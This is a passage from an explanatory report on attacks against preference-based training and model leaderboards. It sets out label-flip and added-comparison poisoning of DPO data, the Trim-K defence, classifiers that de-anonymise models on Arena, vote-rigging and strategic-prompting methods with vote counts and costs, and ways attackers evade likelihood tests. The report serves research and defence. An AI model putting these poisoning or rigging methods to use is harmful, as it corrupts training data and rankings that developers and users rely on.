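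Finding the best set of flips is computationally hard in general, so Yang and colleagues developed two approximate search methods. In one test on real preference data, they secretly flipped 7 of 50 comparisons and used the resulting model as the target. Both methods found the same seven flips, one in 0.7 seconds and the other in about a seven-thousandth of a second. In a related test, the flips moved the model about 19 times as far from the honestly trained one as the distance that still separated it from the target. These results show that the search works when a small attack exists. Because the researchers built the target from seven flips, the test doesn't measure how many an attacker would need to reach a harmful goal of their own choosing.

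### When the attacker can only add comparisons

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analysed an attacker who adds new comparisons without changing the existing ones. The attacker aims to bring the trained model's behaviour within a chosen distance of a target, using as few additions as possible. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number of additions must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

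The opening example follows the same rule. If A leads by 700 to 300, the attacker must add 401 votes or flip 201 targeted ones. If A leads by 700,000 to 300,000, the attacker must add 400,001 or flip 200,001. Both numbers grow in proportion to the size of the vote, but adding is harder at either size because the honest votes stay in the data and the attacker has to outweigh them.

An attacker has to outweigh only the honest data that bears on the target. If a dataset has a million comparisons but only 1,000 involve A and B, the attacker still needs just 401 additions, or 0.04% of the dataset. The relevant data is harder to count in a language model, because comparisons on one subject can also affect answers on another. Some of Nika and colleagues' bounds reflect this by depending on both the number of existing comparisons and how they are spread across the model's features. An attacker with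 a narrow, unusual target may therefore need far fewer additions than the size of the dataset suggests.

The same analysis also compares the two main training methods, using simplified models. When the attacker's target is far from the starting model, DPO tends to stay closer to the starting model than training with a separate reward model does, so it is harder to push towards an extreme target.

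Even this attacker is more powerful than a chatbot user. Nika and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all the existing data and the training method, and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. The bounds show what a very well-informed attacker could achieve, and most users would probably need more additions to get the same result.

### Correcting for random errors

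If a developer knows the rate of random mistakes, a change to the training loss can remove their average effect. The loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise, and it is small when the model agrees with the stated preference. With a flip rate e below one half, the corrected loss for each comparison is

((1 − e) × loss of the stated preference − e × loss of the reversed one) / (1 − 2e)

Let a be the loss for the voter's true preference and b the loss for its reverse. With probability 1 − e, the record is right and the corrected loss is ((1 − e)a − eb)/(1 − 2e). With probability e, the record is wrong and a and b swap places. In the average of the two cases the b terms cancel, leaving

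((1 − e)^2 − e^2) × a / (1 − 2e) = a

since (1 − e)^2 − e^2 equals 1 − 2e. On average, the developer trains on the loss that error-free data would have given.

The same weights recover the true vote counts in the opening example. After 10% of the votes are flipped at random, A leads by 660 to 340. The corrected number of wins is (0.9 × 660 − 0.1 × 340)/0.8 = 700 for A and (0.9 × 340 − 0.1 × 660)/0.8 = 300 for B.

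After 201 targeted flips, B leads by 501 to 499. Even if the developer knows the exact flip rate, 20.1%, correcting for it gives about 501.7 for B and 498.3 for A, so B's false lead grows from 2 votes to more than 3. The correction multiplies the lead by 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate. It can restore a lead that random errors have reduced, but for any e below one half it can't change which side is ahead.

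The calculation relies on every comparison having the same chance of being wrong, whichever answer the voter preferred. An attacker who flips only A's wins violates this condition. An attacker can also keep the overall flip rate low by concentrating on one subject. If someone flips all 1,000 comparisons on one subject in a dataset of 100,000, the overall flip rate is 1%, and a correction based on that rate increases every lead by 2%, including the wrong answer's lead on the attacked subject.

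Even with purely random errors, the correction makes the results much less stable at a flip rate of 40%, because it multiplies every lead by five, including leads that arose by chance. The developer also needs a good estimate of e. If the true rate is 5% but the developer assumes 10%, a genuine result of 700 to 300 will appear as 725 to 275.

### Removing the comparisons that could do most harm

According to Yang, Xu and Lai, most earlier work on making DPO robust dealt with random errors or changes in people's preferences. Their paper *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) proposes a defence against targeted label flips. It uses the constant effect of each flip to protect the training data. The size of that effect depends on the two answers but not on which one is recorded as the winner, so a developer can calculate how much harm each flip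 could do without knowing which labels are false.

Their method, Trim-K, ranks the comparisons by this impact score and removes the K highest before training, whether or not they were flipped. A softer version keeps these comparisons but reduces their weight, with larger reductions for higher scores.

For any set of up to K flips, the guarantee limits how far the gradient in the defended training can differ from the one that ordinary DPO would produce on the full, honest data. Part of this difference comes from discarding good comparisons, and the rest from flips that survive the trimming. With N comparisons, the surviving flips contribute at most Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the highest impact score left after trimming. Under further assumptions, the final weights also stay within a fixed distance of those trained on honest data, however long training lasts.

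Suppose a dataset has 100 comparisons, of which five have an impact score of 2 and the rest a score of 0.2. In ordinary DPO, five well-chosen flips could change the average gradient by up to 5 × 2/100 = 0.1. If the developer trims the top five, the worst five surviving flips can change it by only 5 × 0.2/95, or about 0.01. But the general limit on the harm from discarding honest data is (5 × 0.2 + 5 × 2)/100 = 0.11. The guaranteed limit is the sum of the two, about 0.12, which is worse than the limit of 0.1 with no defence.

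This happens in general because the simplest form of the guarantee includes the whole potential effect of the discarded comparisons. Trimming may do far less harm in practice, especially if the model can learn the same things from the remaining data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rank training methods, so the case for trimming depends on experiments.

They tested it on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far each model's choices among 100 candidate answers were from those of a model trained on honest data, with zero meaning no difference. One attack flipped only the labels of the comparisons with the highest impact scores. Under that attack, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the soft version and 0.018 for Trim-K.

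Trim-K suits that attack best because it removes exactly the comparisons the attacker flipped. The second attack used the researchers' own search method to aim for a particular target, so its flips were more spread out. All the methods compared on this attack included a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Trim-K reduced the distance from 0.130 without trimming to 0.118, an improvement of about 9%, and the soft version improved it by about 5%. An attacker who knows of the defence would presumably avoid the comparisons it removes, so these smaller improvements seem a better guide to its practical value.

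In further tests on three datasets, trimming combined with the penalty did better than ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20–30% of the labels. With fewer flips, losing good data could outweigh the benefit. These experiments used log-linear models with 384 features, and the researchers describe their tests on more complex models as preliminary. The guarantee also fails if the attacker flips more than K labels, while setting K too high discards useful data. A developer who knows which labels came from untrusted annotators could use the number of those labels as K, but a site open to the public may have no such limit.

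Impact scores can't identify false votes when every comparison has the same score. This would happen if A and B in the opening example were two answers to the same prompt. After 201 targeted flips, Trim-K would remove 201 votes arbitrarily and leave B ahead by roughly 400 to 399. To find the false votes, the operator would need information that the comparisons don't contain, such as which account cast each vote.

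## Simulated attacks on real leaderboard votes

Researchers have simulated attacks on Arena by adding false votes to logs of real votes from the site and recalculating the leaderboard offline. They estimate that an attacker would need anywhere from a few hundred to many thousands of votes to promote a model, depending on which model it is, how many votes it already has, and whether the study counts votes or prompts.

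### Recognising a model from its answer

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested two ways of de-anonymising answers on 22 models. The simpler was to ask the model who it is. One such question revealed the name or maker of seven well-known models more than 90% of the time, but it almost never worked on some others. This method is also of little use on Arena, which discards votes when an answer names its model.

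The other way was to train a small classifier. For each prompt, the researchers collected 50 answers from the target model and 50 from a mixture of other models. They used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, to separate the two groups by how often each word appeared in an answer. They then tested the classifier on answers it had not seen. For seven models answering ordinary English prompts, it was right 92–96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only the number of words in the answer gave 67–78% accuracy. Models differed more on prompts about mathematics or code and in some other languages. With the best type of prompt, accuracy exceeded 95% for most models.

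Identifying which model wrote an answer is much easier than identifying the author of an arbitrary text, because the attacker picks the prompt and can study the models' answers to it beforehand. Fleisig and colleagues tried to identify models from answers to prompts that other Arena users had written. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, they calculated how likely each candidate model was to produce the answer. When they acted only on their most confident guesses, more than 80% were right for six of the seven open-weight models. For three proprietary models, they could only compare the answer with a new one from the candidate, and they were right 40–50% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

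Some attacks require the attacker to recognise every model. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a single classifier to tell 25 models apart. On new prompts it identified the right model about 79% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. They also tested it on 180 answers that three models gave through Arena itself to prompts outside its training data, and it identified 161 correctly.

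### Voting only when the target appears

The first of these papers then used a log of 1.67 million votes from about 477,000 users to simulate an attacker who votes only when the classifier detects the target. The researchers assumed that the classifier was 95% accurate and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 "interactions", counting every submitted prompt as an interaction whether or not a vote followed.

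| Target's starting rank | Votes it already had | New rank | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 20,071 | 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th | 47,703 | 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th | 47,703 | 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th (last) | 2,443 | 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 129th (last) | 2,443 | 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The attacker needs so many interactions because each of the 129 models appears in only about 1.6% of evenly drawn pairs.

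Changing a low-ranked model's position takes fewer extra votes, mainly because the model has fewer votes to begin with. An extra 381 wins equals 16% of the last-ranked model's existing votes but only 0.8% of the fifth-ranked model's.

The number of votes needed also depends on the gap to the next model. The fifth-ranked model needed 322 votes to reach fourth place but 2,367 to reach third. The paper's results include exceptions to its claim that fewer than 1,000 votes will move a model by one place. Raising the fourth-ranked model to third took 1,236 votes, and pushing the third-ranked model down to fourth took 3,125.

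The headline figures seem to leave out false alarms, which would outnumber correct identifications at a 5% error rate because the target appears so rarely. In 206,000 interactions, a classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of the pairs without the target would do so about 10,000 times. The 3,127 votes are 1.5% of the interactions, which is roughly how often the target appeared, so they probably exclude votes cast by mistake. The mistaken votes would go to many different models and might not affect the target's rank much. When the simulated attacker voted at random whenever it did not detect the target, raising the fifth model to first took 192,000 interactions, slightly fewer than before. But a real attacker with this classifier would cast several times as many false votes as the published count.

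### Votes on pairs that leave the target out

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears leaves 98% of the pairs unused. Min and colleagues found a way to use them. The Bradley-Terry model calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can change the target's rank.

Suppose a leaderboard has three models, and each pair has 100 votes:

- A and B win 50 each against the other.
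- A beats C by 60 to 40.
- B beats C by 65 to 35.

B ranks above A because it has done better against C. An attacker who supports A then adds nine votes for C over B. B has now won 65 of 109 comparisons with C, or 59.6%, just below A's 60% against C. A therefore moves ahead of B, although the attacker has never voted on A.

| Type of false vote | Number needed to put A ahead of B |
|---|---|
| A over B | 6 |
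| C over B | 9 |
| A over C | 15 |

A vote for C over B helps A more than a vote for A over C, because C usually loses to B and an unexpected result changes the scores more than an expected one.

On a leaderboard with 129 models, the model directly above the target appears no more often than the target does. But an attacker who wants to gain ten places can also vote against any of the ten models directly above the target. About 16% of pairs contain the target or one of those ten. Votes on the remaining pairs have smaller, indirect effects. If model D loses to a weak model, for example, the Bradley-Terry model gives less credit to every model that has beaten D, which lowers the scores of some of the target's rivals more than the target's own.

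Min and colleagues' attacker considers every possible vote on each pair, including a tie or an abstention, and chooses the one that most improves the target's score relative to the model directly above it. The attacker needs the full vote history and the identity of both models to do this. In another version, the attacker estimates each vote's effect from the published scores alone.

The simulations tested both versions of the attack on about 1.7 million votes, with six target models whose average rank was 92nd. When the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 interactions raised the targets by ten places on average. Voting only when the target appeared raised them by five places. Even if the site never showed the target, votes on other models raised it by five or six places.

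Voting on every pair takes fewer prompts but far more false votes. An attacker who voted only when the target appeared needed 20,000 interactions to raise it five places on average, and the target would have appeared in only about 310 of them. An attacker who voted on every pair achieved the same gain in 5,000 interactions, but cast up to 5,000 false votes. The better choice depends on whether the site limits prompts or suspicious votes more strictly.

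Min and colleagues claim in their abstract that "hundreds" of votes are enough to improve a ranking. The smallest number of votes in their detailed results is 5,000, for an average gain of five places. That is about 1,000 votes per place, so a few hundred could plausibly lift some models by one place. Near the top of the ranking, 20,000 votes moved the models in third, fourth and fifth place by one place at most.

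The researchers also ran a smaller but more realistic test with 25 models, about 23,000 votes and their trained classifier, which made mistakes. Four target models rose about five places on average when the attacker had the vote history, and three when the attacker had only the published scores. An attacker who voted only for the target raised it about two places, even though the researchers assumed that this attacker always recognised it.

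*InterPol* (2026) simulates a compromise between these strategies on about 140,000 newer votes. The attacker votes for the target when it appears and otherwise votes against any of the top three models, so it needs to recognise only four models. On a site with 129 models, about 6% of pairs would contain at least one of those four.

### A simple rule and the Borda count

Fleisig and colleagues compared two attacks on a public dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Each attack added at most 10,000 false votes. One attack recalculates the scores before every vote, much like Min and colleagues' method. It raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten.

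The other attack requires no calculation. The attacker votes for the target when it appears and otherwise for the worse of the two models. They only need to recognise the target, because for any other pair they can vote against their honest preference. This raised models by up to 15 places. Its largest gains were smaller than those from recalculation, but it worked better near the top, bringing 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for recalculation. The models above a high-ranked target win most of their comparisons, so a vote for the worse model usually counts against them when they appear.

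The limit of 10,000 votes is high, at about 10% of the dataset, but many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 added votes.

Fleisig and colleagues explain these results through the Borda count, an election method in which each voter ranks all the candidates. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets three points, the second two and the third one. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier found that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to many people's preferences implicitly ranks the options by Borda count. Both methods reward a candidate for each rival it beats, including irrelevant ones. If every pair of models has the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ranks the models by total wins.

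The Borda count is known to be vulnerable to strategic voting. Suppose 52 voters rank the candidates B, A, C and 48 rank them A, B, C, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third. B wins by 252 points to 248. If five of A's supporters falsely rank C above B, B falls to 247 and A wins, even though no voter has changed their ranking of A relative to B. A false vote for C over B has the same effect on a model leaderboard. Kiribati has used the Borda count in some elections, and Fleisig and colleagues cite research that documents effective strategic voting there.

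### Honest votes on chosen prompts

Fleisig and colleagues simulated strategic prompting, in which the attacker votes honestly but on questions chosen to favour the target model. They found the language in which each model ranked highest, then added up to 10,000 copies of existing votes in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 38th to 23rd with prompts in Croatian. As few as 500 added votes changed some models' ranks.

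Strategic prompting works because the leaderboard gives every vote equal weight regardless of its subject. If a model wins 70% of comparisons in Hungarian and 45% in other languages, its overall record depends on the share of comparisons that are in Hungarian. An attacker can therefore raise its rank by submitting more Hungarian prompts, without having to identify the models. When prompts were sorted by features such as creativity or mathematics instead of language, the largest gain was 14 places. Combining strategic prompting with submitting extra copies of other models raised one model by 45 places.

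Some of these gains may come from luck in small samples. A language needed only 20 votes to qualify, so the simulation could copy each vote hundreds of times. Suppose a model truly wins half its comparisons in every language and has five comparisons in each of 40 languages. By chance, it would win at least four of the five in seven or eight of those languages. Copying those votes would preserve the lucky record. A real attacker would submit new prompts, and the model would win about half of the new comparisons. Fleisig and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of a large gain was a small number of votes in the chosen language, which is consistent with this concern.

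The method probably still works when the target has an advantage, such as being the only model that can write the language well. It can also affect later research, because developers who reuse prompts from the site to test new models will inherit the skewed selection and favour models with similar strengths.

### Removing votes and replacing them at random

Close rankings can change without an attack. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing 2 of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model came first, and removing 3 changed the top five.

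They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. Every change they report is therefore real, but the method may miss even smaller sets of votes with the same effect because it does not try every combination.

The two removed votes were a loss by GPT-4-1106-preview to the model ranked 43rd and a loss to the model ranked 45th. Removing them lifted it past GPT-4-0125-preview, a later version of the same model. Unexpected losses like these have a large effect on a model's score. If the Bradley-Terry formula gives a model an 80% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down with a strength of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent.

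Even so, two votes could matter only because the leading models were almost tied. The change in a model's score from removing one loss is roughly

strength of the loss / sum of p(1 − p) over the model's comparisons

where p is its predicted chance of winning each comparison. Suppose a model has 5,000 comparisons and p(1 − p) averages 0.2, so the sum is 1,000. Removing two losses with a strength of 0.8 raises its score by 1.6/1,000, or about 0.3 Elo points. A lead that small says almost nothing about which model people prefer.

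A user cannot carry out this attack, because it requires deleting other people's votes. Someone with write access to the database could do it, but Huang and colleagues designed the method to check collected data, with no attacker in mind. A user might get the same effect by adding three or four wins over equally strong opponents. They would still have to wait for the model to appear, and new honest votes could easily change such a narrow lead in the meantime.

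Most of the other rankings they checked were less fragile. Changing first place took 18 of 10,501 votes on an Arena leaderboard for web design and 61 of 24,469 on one for search. It took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, on MT-bench, where experts judged six models on carefully designed questions. Huang and colleagues suggest the expert judges and better questions may explain MT-bench's stability, though a wider gap between the leading models would also help.

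Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, studied careless voters as well as malicious ones. They found that if 10% of votes were of poor quality, a model could move by up to five places. Huang and colleagues explain that the test of careless voting replaced 10% of the votes with random choices, which moved two models by up to that much.

If the original votes had no ties, about half of the random choices would match the votes they replaced, so this is like flipping 5% of the results. On average, this should shrink every lead without reversing it, as in the earlier example of random errors. In a dataset of about 55,000 votes, however, chance variation can be larger than the gaps between neighbouring models. A small change in score could move a model past five rivals just above it. Zhao and colleagues examined only three models, so others on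 the leaderboard could move more than five places.

### Why the vote counts differ

The attacks are easier to compare as shares of the votes in each dataset:

| Study and target | False votes | Share of all votes | Gain | Models ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, last-ranked model | 1,304 | 0.08% | 50 places | 129 |
| The same study, fifth-ranked model | 3,127 | 0.19% | 4 places | 129 |
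| Min and colleagues, six models averaging 92nd | Up to 20,000 | About 1% | 10 places on average | 129 |
| Fleisig and colleagues, best result | Up to 10,000 | Up to 10% | 20 places | 55 |

These shares still don't follow a simple pattern, partly because the Elo gap between adjacent ranks varies. Fleisig and colleagues found that the best predictor of gains from false votes was the number of models within 50 Elo points above the target. A model just below a cluster of close rivals can pass several of them with a small score increase, while the fifth-ranked model may face a wide gap after moving up one place. Gains in Elo points would be easier to compare than gains in rank.

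A study's best result is also a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker usually has a particular model to promote and cannot choose whichever one is easiest to move. The 20-place gain reported by Fleisig and colleagues is the largest among all the models they tested, while the ten-place gain reported by Min and colleagues is an average over six models.

An attacker who recognises every model can vote on every pair, and so needs fewer prompts but casts more false votes. Mistakes in recognising models weaken the attack whether or not the attacker votes on every pair. When Min and colleagues hid the models' identities in half of the pairs, the average gain from voting on every pair fell from about ten places to between four and six.

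Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of their dataset from a quarter of the original to double, and found that false votes equal to about 10% of the total produced roughly the same gain each time. The number of false votes needed for a given gain therefore grows in proportion to the dataset, as it did in the mathematical results for added comparisons. They created the larger datasets by resampling existing votes, so they did not test what happens when a leaderboard also gains new models.

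A model's own vote count is a better measure of its resistance to manipulation than the site's total, so the addition of new models matters. Fleisig and colleagues report that Arena's text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes and the site has about 300 models. Compared with the log of 1.67 million votes and 129 models, the total has tripled, but the average number of votes per model has risen only from about 26,000 to 33,000. If the score gaps were the same, moving a typical fifth-ranked model to first might take about 4,000 false votes instead of 3,127. The number of interactions would rise much more, to around 600,000, because each model would appear in only 0.7% of pairs.

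This rough estimate assumes evenly drawn pairs and does not apply to new models, which are much easier to promote. Fleisig and colleagues expect their results to apply best to Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, which have about as many votes as their dataset.

None of these studies tried to move the live ranking, since a successful test would have corrupted data that other people rely on. Their main results therefore show how many false votes must be counted to change the ranking. If Arena discarded half of an attacker's votes, the attacker would have to cast twice as many.

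## Detecting dishonest voters and raising their costs

An attacker who recognises a model and votes for it casts votes that pass every protocol check. Operators can still make those votes more expensive to cast, or look for voters whose choices differ from other people's. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for the attacker's costs:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × account cost + N × cost per action + cost of identifying models

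N is the number of actions (prompts or votes) in the attack, m is the number the site allows from each account, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. On a site with no controls, one account can perform every action at almost no cost, so the attacker's main expense is identifying models. The researchers estimate this at no more than $440. The attacker would spend $2.20 on each of 200 prompts to buy 50 answers from each of 30 models, then use the answers to train classifiers.

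In the simulations, raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took 206,000 interactions. The table shows how much three controls would add to the cost of that attack. The prices of accounts and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) and the limit of 100 prompts are illustrative assumptions.

| Control | Price | Calculation | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login, with 100 prompts per account | $0.50 per account (assumed) | 2,060 × $0.50 | $1,030 |
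| A CAPTCHA for every prompt | $0.002 each (assumed) | 206,000 × $0.002 | $412 |
| A new prompt every time | $2.20 each (the paper's estimate) | 206,000 × $2.20 | $453,200 |

The first two amounts would do little to deter a company whose revenue depends on its ranking. The attack might cost the operator more than the accounts cost the attacker, since generating two answers to each of the 206,000 prompts would cost about $1,055 at the highest model price in the paper.

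### Login and rate limits

A site that requires login can tie each account to an email address, a phone number or a social media profile. Most honest users already have one of these, while an attacker has to obtain hundreds or thousands. The protection depends on how hard these credentials are to get. If a verified phone number cost $5, the accounts in the example would cost $10,300 instead of $1,030.

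Requiring users to log in can also change who takes part and what they ask. The researchers warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. Someone might avoid asking about an illness or a dispute at work, for example, and the ranking would then be a poorer measure of how models answer such questions.

The paper suggests basing the rate limit, m, on the behaviour of honest users, perhaps setting it at their median. This would restrict nearly half of them, although most might not notice a limit somewhat above the median. Users in the study's voting log cast only 3.5 votes each on average. With a limit of ten prompts per account, the attacker in the example would need 20,600 accounts, which would cost $10,300.

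In these figures, m is a lifetime limit, but most rate limits reset. If each account can submit 100 prompts a day, an attacker who spreads the work over 30 days needs only 69 accounts, which cost less than $35. A daily limit therefore slows an attack but adds little to its cost unless the operator detects and closes the accounts before the attack ends.

The number of accounts an attacker needs also depends on whether the site limits prompts or votes. The simulated attacker submitted 206,000 prompts but voted on the target only 3,127 times. With a lifetime limit of 100 votes per account and no limit on prompts, 32 accounts would be enough.

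### CAPTCHAs and new prompts

Attackers can pay commercial services to solve CAPTCHAs, so a CAPTCHA adds a small price to each of their actions. The burden is greater for honest users, who spend time solving the puzzles themselves. Arena claims 60 million conversations per month. If each one required a ten-second puzzle, its users would spend about 167,000 hours a month solving them. An operator can reduce this burden by showing puzzles only when a session looks automated.

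Requiring new prompts seems far more effective. The site rejects or gives less weight to votes on prompts that someone has already used, so an attacker can no longer rely on 200 prepared prompts. They have to collect answers and train a classifier for each new prompt before submitting it, when they don't yet know whether the target will appear. The calculation therefore includes a cost of $2.20 for each of the 206,000 interactions.

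However, the $453,200 figure is probably much too high, because attackers have cheaper ways to recognise models. The single classifier that Min and colleagues used on new prompts needed 4,000 answers from each of 25 models. Those 100,000 answers would cost about $256, at $5 per million tokens (short pieces of text) and 512 tokens per answer. This classifier is 79% accurate, compared with the 95% assumed in the simulations, so the attack would need more prompts, but the attacker would avoid the $2.20 charge per prompt.

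The rule would be even less effective against a model's own provider, who could log every answer the model generates and check whether an answer on Arena appears in the log. A provider could also add a watermark to the model's answers, which is a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words. Neither method requires preparation for each prompt.

Honest users also submit duplicate prompts. Many people ask a chatbot for a cover letter or a joke, so a site that rejected duplicates would lose votes on the most common requests. Giving votes on repeated prompts less weight seems better, since they would still count towards the ranking.

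### Controls on live ranking sites

When the researchers reported the attack, Arena already had a system for detecting malicious users, a filter for answers that name the model that wrote them, Cloudflare's bot protection, and rate limits. By January 2025 it was adding login and Google's reCAPTCHA.

LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, promised to publish its method for identifying anomalous users so that others could reproduce its analysis. Publishing the method lets outsiders check whether the operator is removing votes unfairly, but it also helps attackers avoid detection. LMArena's 2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which the company has since replaced, listed Sybil attacks (in which one person poses as many) among its security concerns. The company planned to add more statistical methods and optional login.

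In April 2026, Arena required login for several features, including its image and video arenas, but did not list text battles among them. Users who log in get higher rate limits, but they cannot sign up with temporary email addresses. Arena also limits how often people can use each model and chat overall, partly to prevent abuse and automated use, and users cannot pay to avoid these limits.

Arena introduced a daily usage limit for all users in June 2026. By August it was testing daily credits, but it exempts battles in its text and code arenas from them. Its other rate limits may still apply to those battles, which supply the votes for two of its leaderboards. The exemption makes commercial sense because Arena needs the votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does not describe any checks on voters, so outsiders can't tell how much of the earlier detection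 system is still in use.

Some smaller sites have stricter rules. TTS Arena, which compares computer-generated speech, describes its rules in *Voting*. Voters must log in with an account at least 30 days old and listen to enough of each clip before voting. A vote changes the public ratings only if the text came unchanged from the site's own pool of prompts. This prevents people from choosing prompts that favour a particular model. If the site reuses its prompts, though, an attacker could learn in advance how each model reads them.

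*Preventing cheating*, a post by dylanebert, reports that some users of 3D Arena, which ranks models that generate 3D objects, were trying to skew votes against certain models even after the site added login. The site responded by leaving some users' votes out of the totals, and login helped by giving the operator accounts to exclude. The post doesn't include the number of people involved or how the site identified them, but it is a rare public report of attempted manipulation on a live model ranking.

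### Comparing voters with the crowd

If the operator knows how honest people usually vote, it can calculate how probable a user's votes would be for an honest person. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* does this with a likelihood test. The operator multiplies the probabilities of the user's n votes and calculates

T = −2 ln(P(vote 1) × P(vote 2) × ... × P(vote n))

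Improbable votes give a high T. The operator then simulates many honest users who cast the same number of votes and calculates T for each. If fewer than 1% of the simulated users have a T at least as high as the real user's, the test flags the real user.

Suppose honest voters prefer the higher-ranked model in 70% of comparisons, whichever two models appear. Over 100 votes, an honest voter agrees with the ranking about 70 times. A test with a 1% threshold flags anyone who agrees 58 times or fewer. Someone who votes at random agrees about 50 times, and the test catches them 96% of the time.

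With 20 votes per account, the threshold falls to eight agreements, and the test catches a random voter only 25% of the time. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by spreading the votes across more accounts, but the extra accounts cost money. Even if a site sets no limit on votes, detection affects the cost formula by limiting how many an attacker can safely cast from one account. If that number is 20, 206,000 votes require 10,300 accounts.

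Operators can recover some of this lost power by testing related accounts together. Five accounts with 20 random votes each provide as much evidence as one account with 100. But operators need a reason to group them, such as a shared network address or creation date, and these clues will also link honest students at the same university.

An attacker can avoid the test more easily by copying the public ranking. When the target is absent, they vote for the higher-ranked model, which is always the more probable choice. In the example, they would agree with the ranking nearly 100 times out of 100, much more often than an honest voter would, but the test flags only voters who agree too rarely. A test for excessive agreement would catch this attacker, but they could respond by disagreeing 30% of the time.

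The attacker still has to vote for the target, but on a site with 129 models the target appears in only one or two of every 100 pairs. If it is already near the top, most honest people would have voted for it anyway. The researchers found that the test could identify attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but attackers who used the public ranking could easily evade it. In Min and colleagues' simulations, attackers who imitated normal voting on other pairs raised the target by about as many places as those who abstained on them.

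Min and colleagues also ran the test on their own attacks, in which the attacker votes on every pair. The test detected the version that recalculates all the scores before each vote. When the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the target kept more than 85% of its gain in rank. The version that uses only published scores was hard to detect even without this change.

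### Honest people who fail the test

Among 100,000 honest voters, a test with a 1% threshold flags about 1,000. If an attacker adds 100 accounts and the test catches 90, the operator has a list of about 1,090 accounts, only 8% of which belong to the attacker. Deleting all their votes would remove most of the attack, but also the votes of about 1,000 honest voters.

Repeated testing increases the risk of false alarms. If an operator tests an honest user on 12 separate months of votes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^12, or 11%. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the number of honest people flagged in a single round of tests from 1,000 to about ten. But it would also miss more attackers. In the example with 100 votes per account, the test would catch 62% of random voters instead of 96%.

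Because the test looks for unusual preferences, it wrongly flags some kinds of honest voters more than others. A chemist who notices errors in fluent answers may often disagree with the public, and so may someone who writes in a language that the leading models handle badly. If the operator removes these voters, the remaining votes will agree more closely with the existing ranking. The site could then appear more reliable even though it has lost some of its most useful information.

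An operator can reduce the harm by treating a flag as a reason to investigate. It could check whether flagged accounts share a network address, voted at the same times or favoured the same model, and delete votes only when several of these signs are present. A small team could review 1,090 flagged accounts this way, but a site with millions of users would have to automate much of the work or set a stricter threshold.

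### Publishing slightly wrong scores

If attackers escape detection by copying the public ranking, the operator can publish a slightly wrong ranking. The researchers added random noise to the published Bradley-Terry scores and kept the true ones secret. Honest voters judge the answers they see, so their votes should still follow the true scores. An attacker who relies on the published scores will repeat the errors.

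The operator then calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a user's votes under the published scores divided by their probability under the true scores. Suppose the true scores give model A a 55% chance of beating model B, but the published scores give it 45%. A vote for B multiplies the ratio by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and a vote for A multiplies it by 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. An attacker who always votes for the model with the higher published score will push the ratio above 100 after 23 votes on such pairs, while one who votes for B 55% of the time, matching the published scores, needs about 230 votes.

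The error in this example changes the gap between A and B by about 70 Elo points, nearly twice the distance from second to tenth place in LMArena's sample leaderboard. With an error of 10 points, the operator would need about 11,000 votes to detect the more careful attacker, because an error one-seventh the size requires about 49 times as many votes. If the error is small enough to leave the ranking nearly intact, the operator may therefore catch only careless attackers.

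The researchers' experiments showed the same trade-off. More noise improved detection but moved models further from their true places in the ranking. This is a serious drawback for a site meant to publish an accurate ranking, particularly when a company may advertise that its model came first.

Secret scores also conflict with open data. Arena promises that anyone can audit its leaderboard using public data, and in 2025 LMArena committed to releasing all the votes behind its public leaderboard. An attacker with those votes could calculate the true scores. Adding different noise to the scores each user sees would help the operator trace who copied them, but an attacker with 100 accounts could average the 100 versions and reduce the error to about a tenth of its original size.

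### Filtering votes instead of voters

Min and colleagues tested two simpler defences. One discards a user's next 200 votes after the user makes the same choice many times in a row. It counts abstentions as choices, which matters because an attacker who votes only for the target abstains on about 98% of pairs. Even when the defence allowed 100 identical choices before acting, it removed 80% of this attacker's gain in rank. The attacker can defeat it by voting at random on the other pairs, though this makes the likelihood test more effective.

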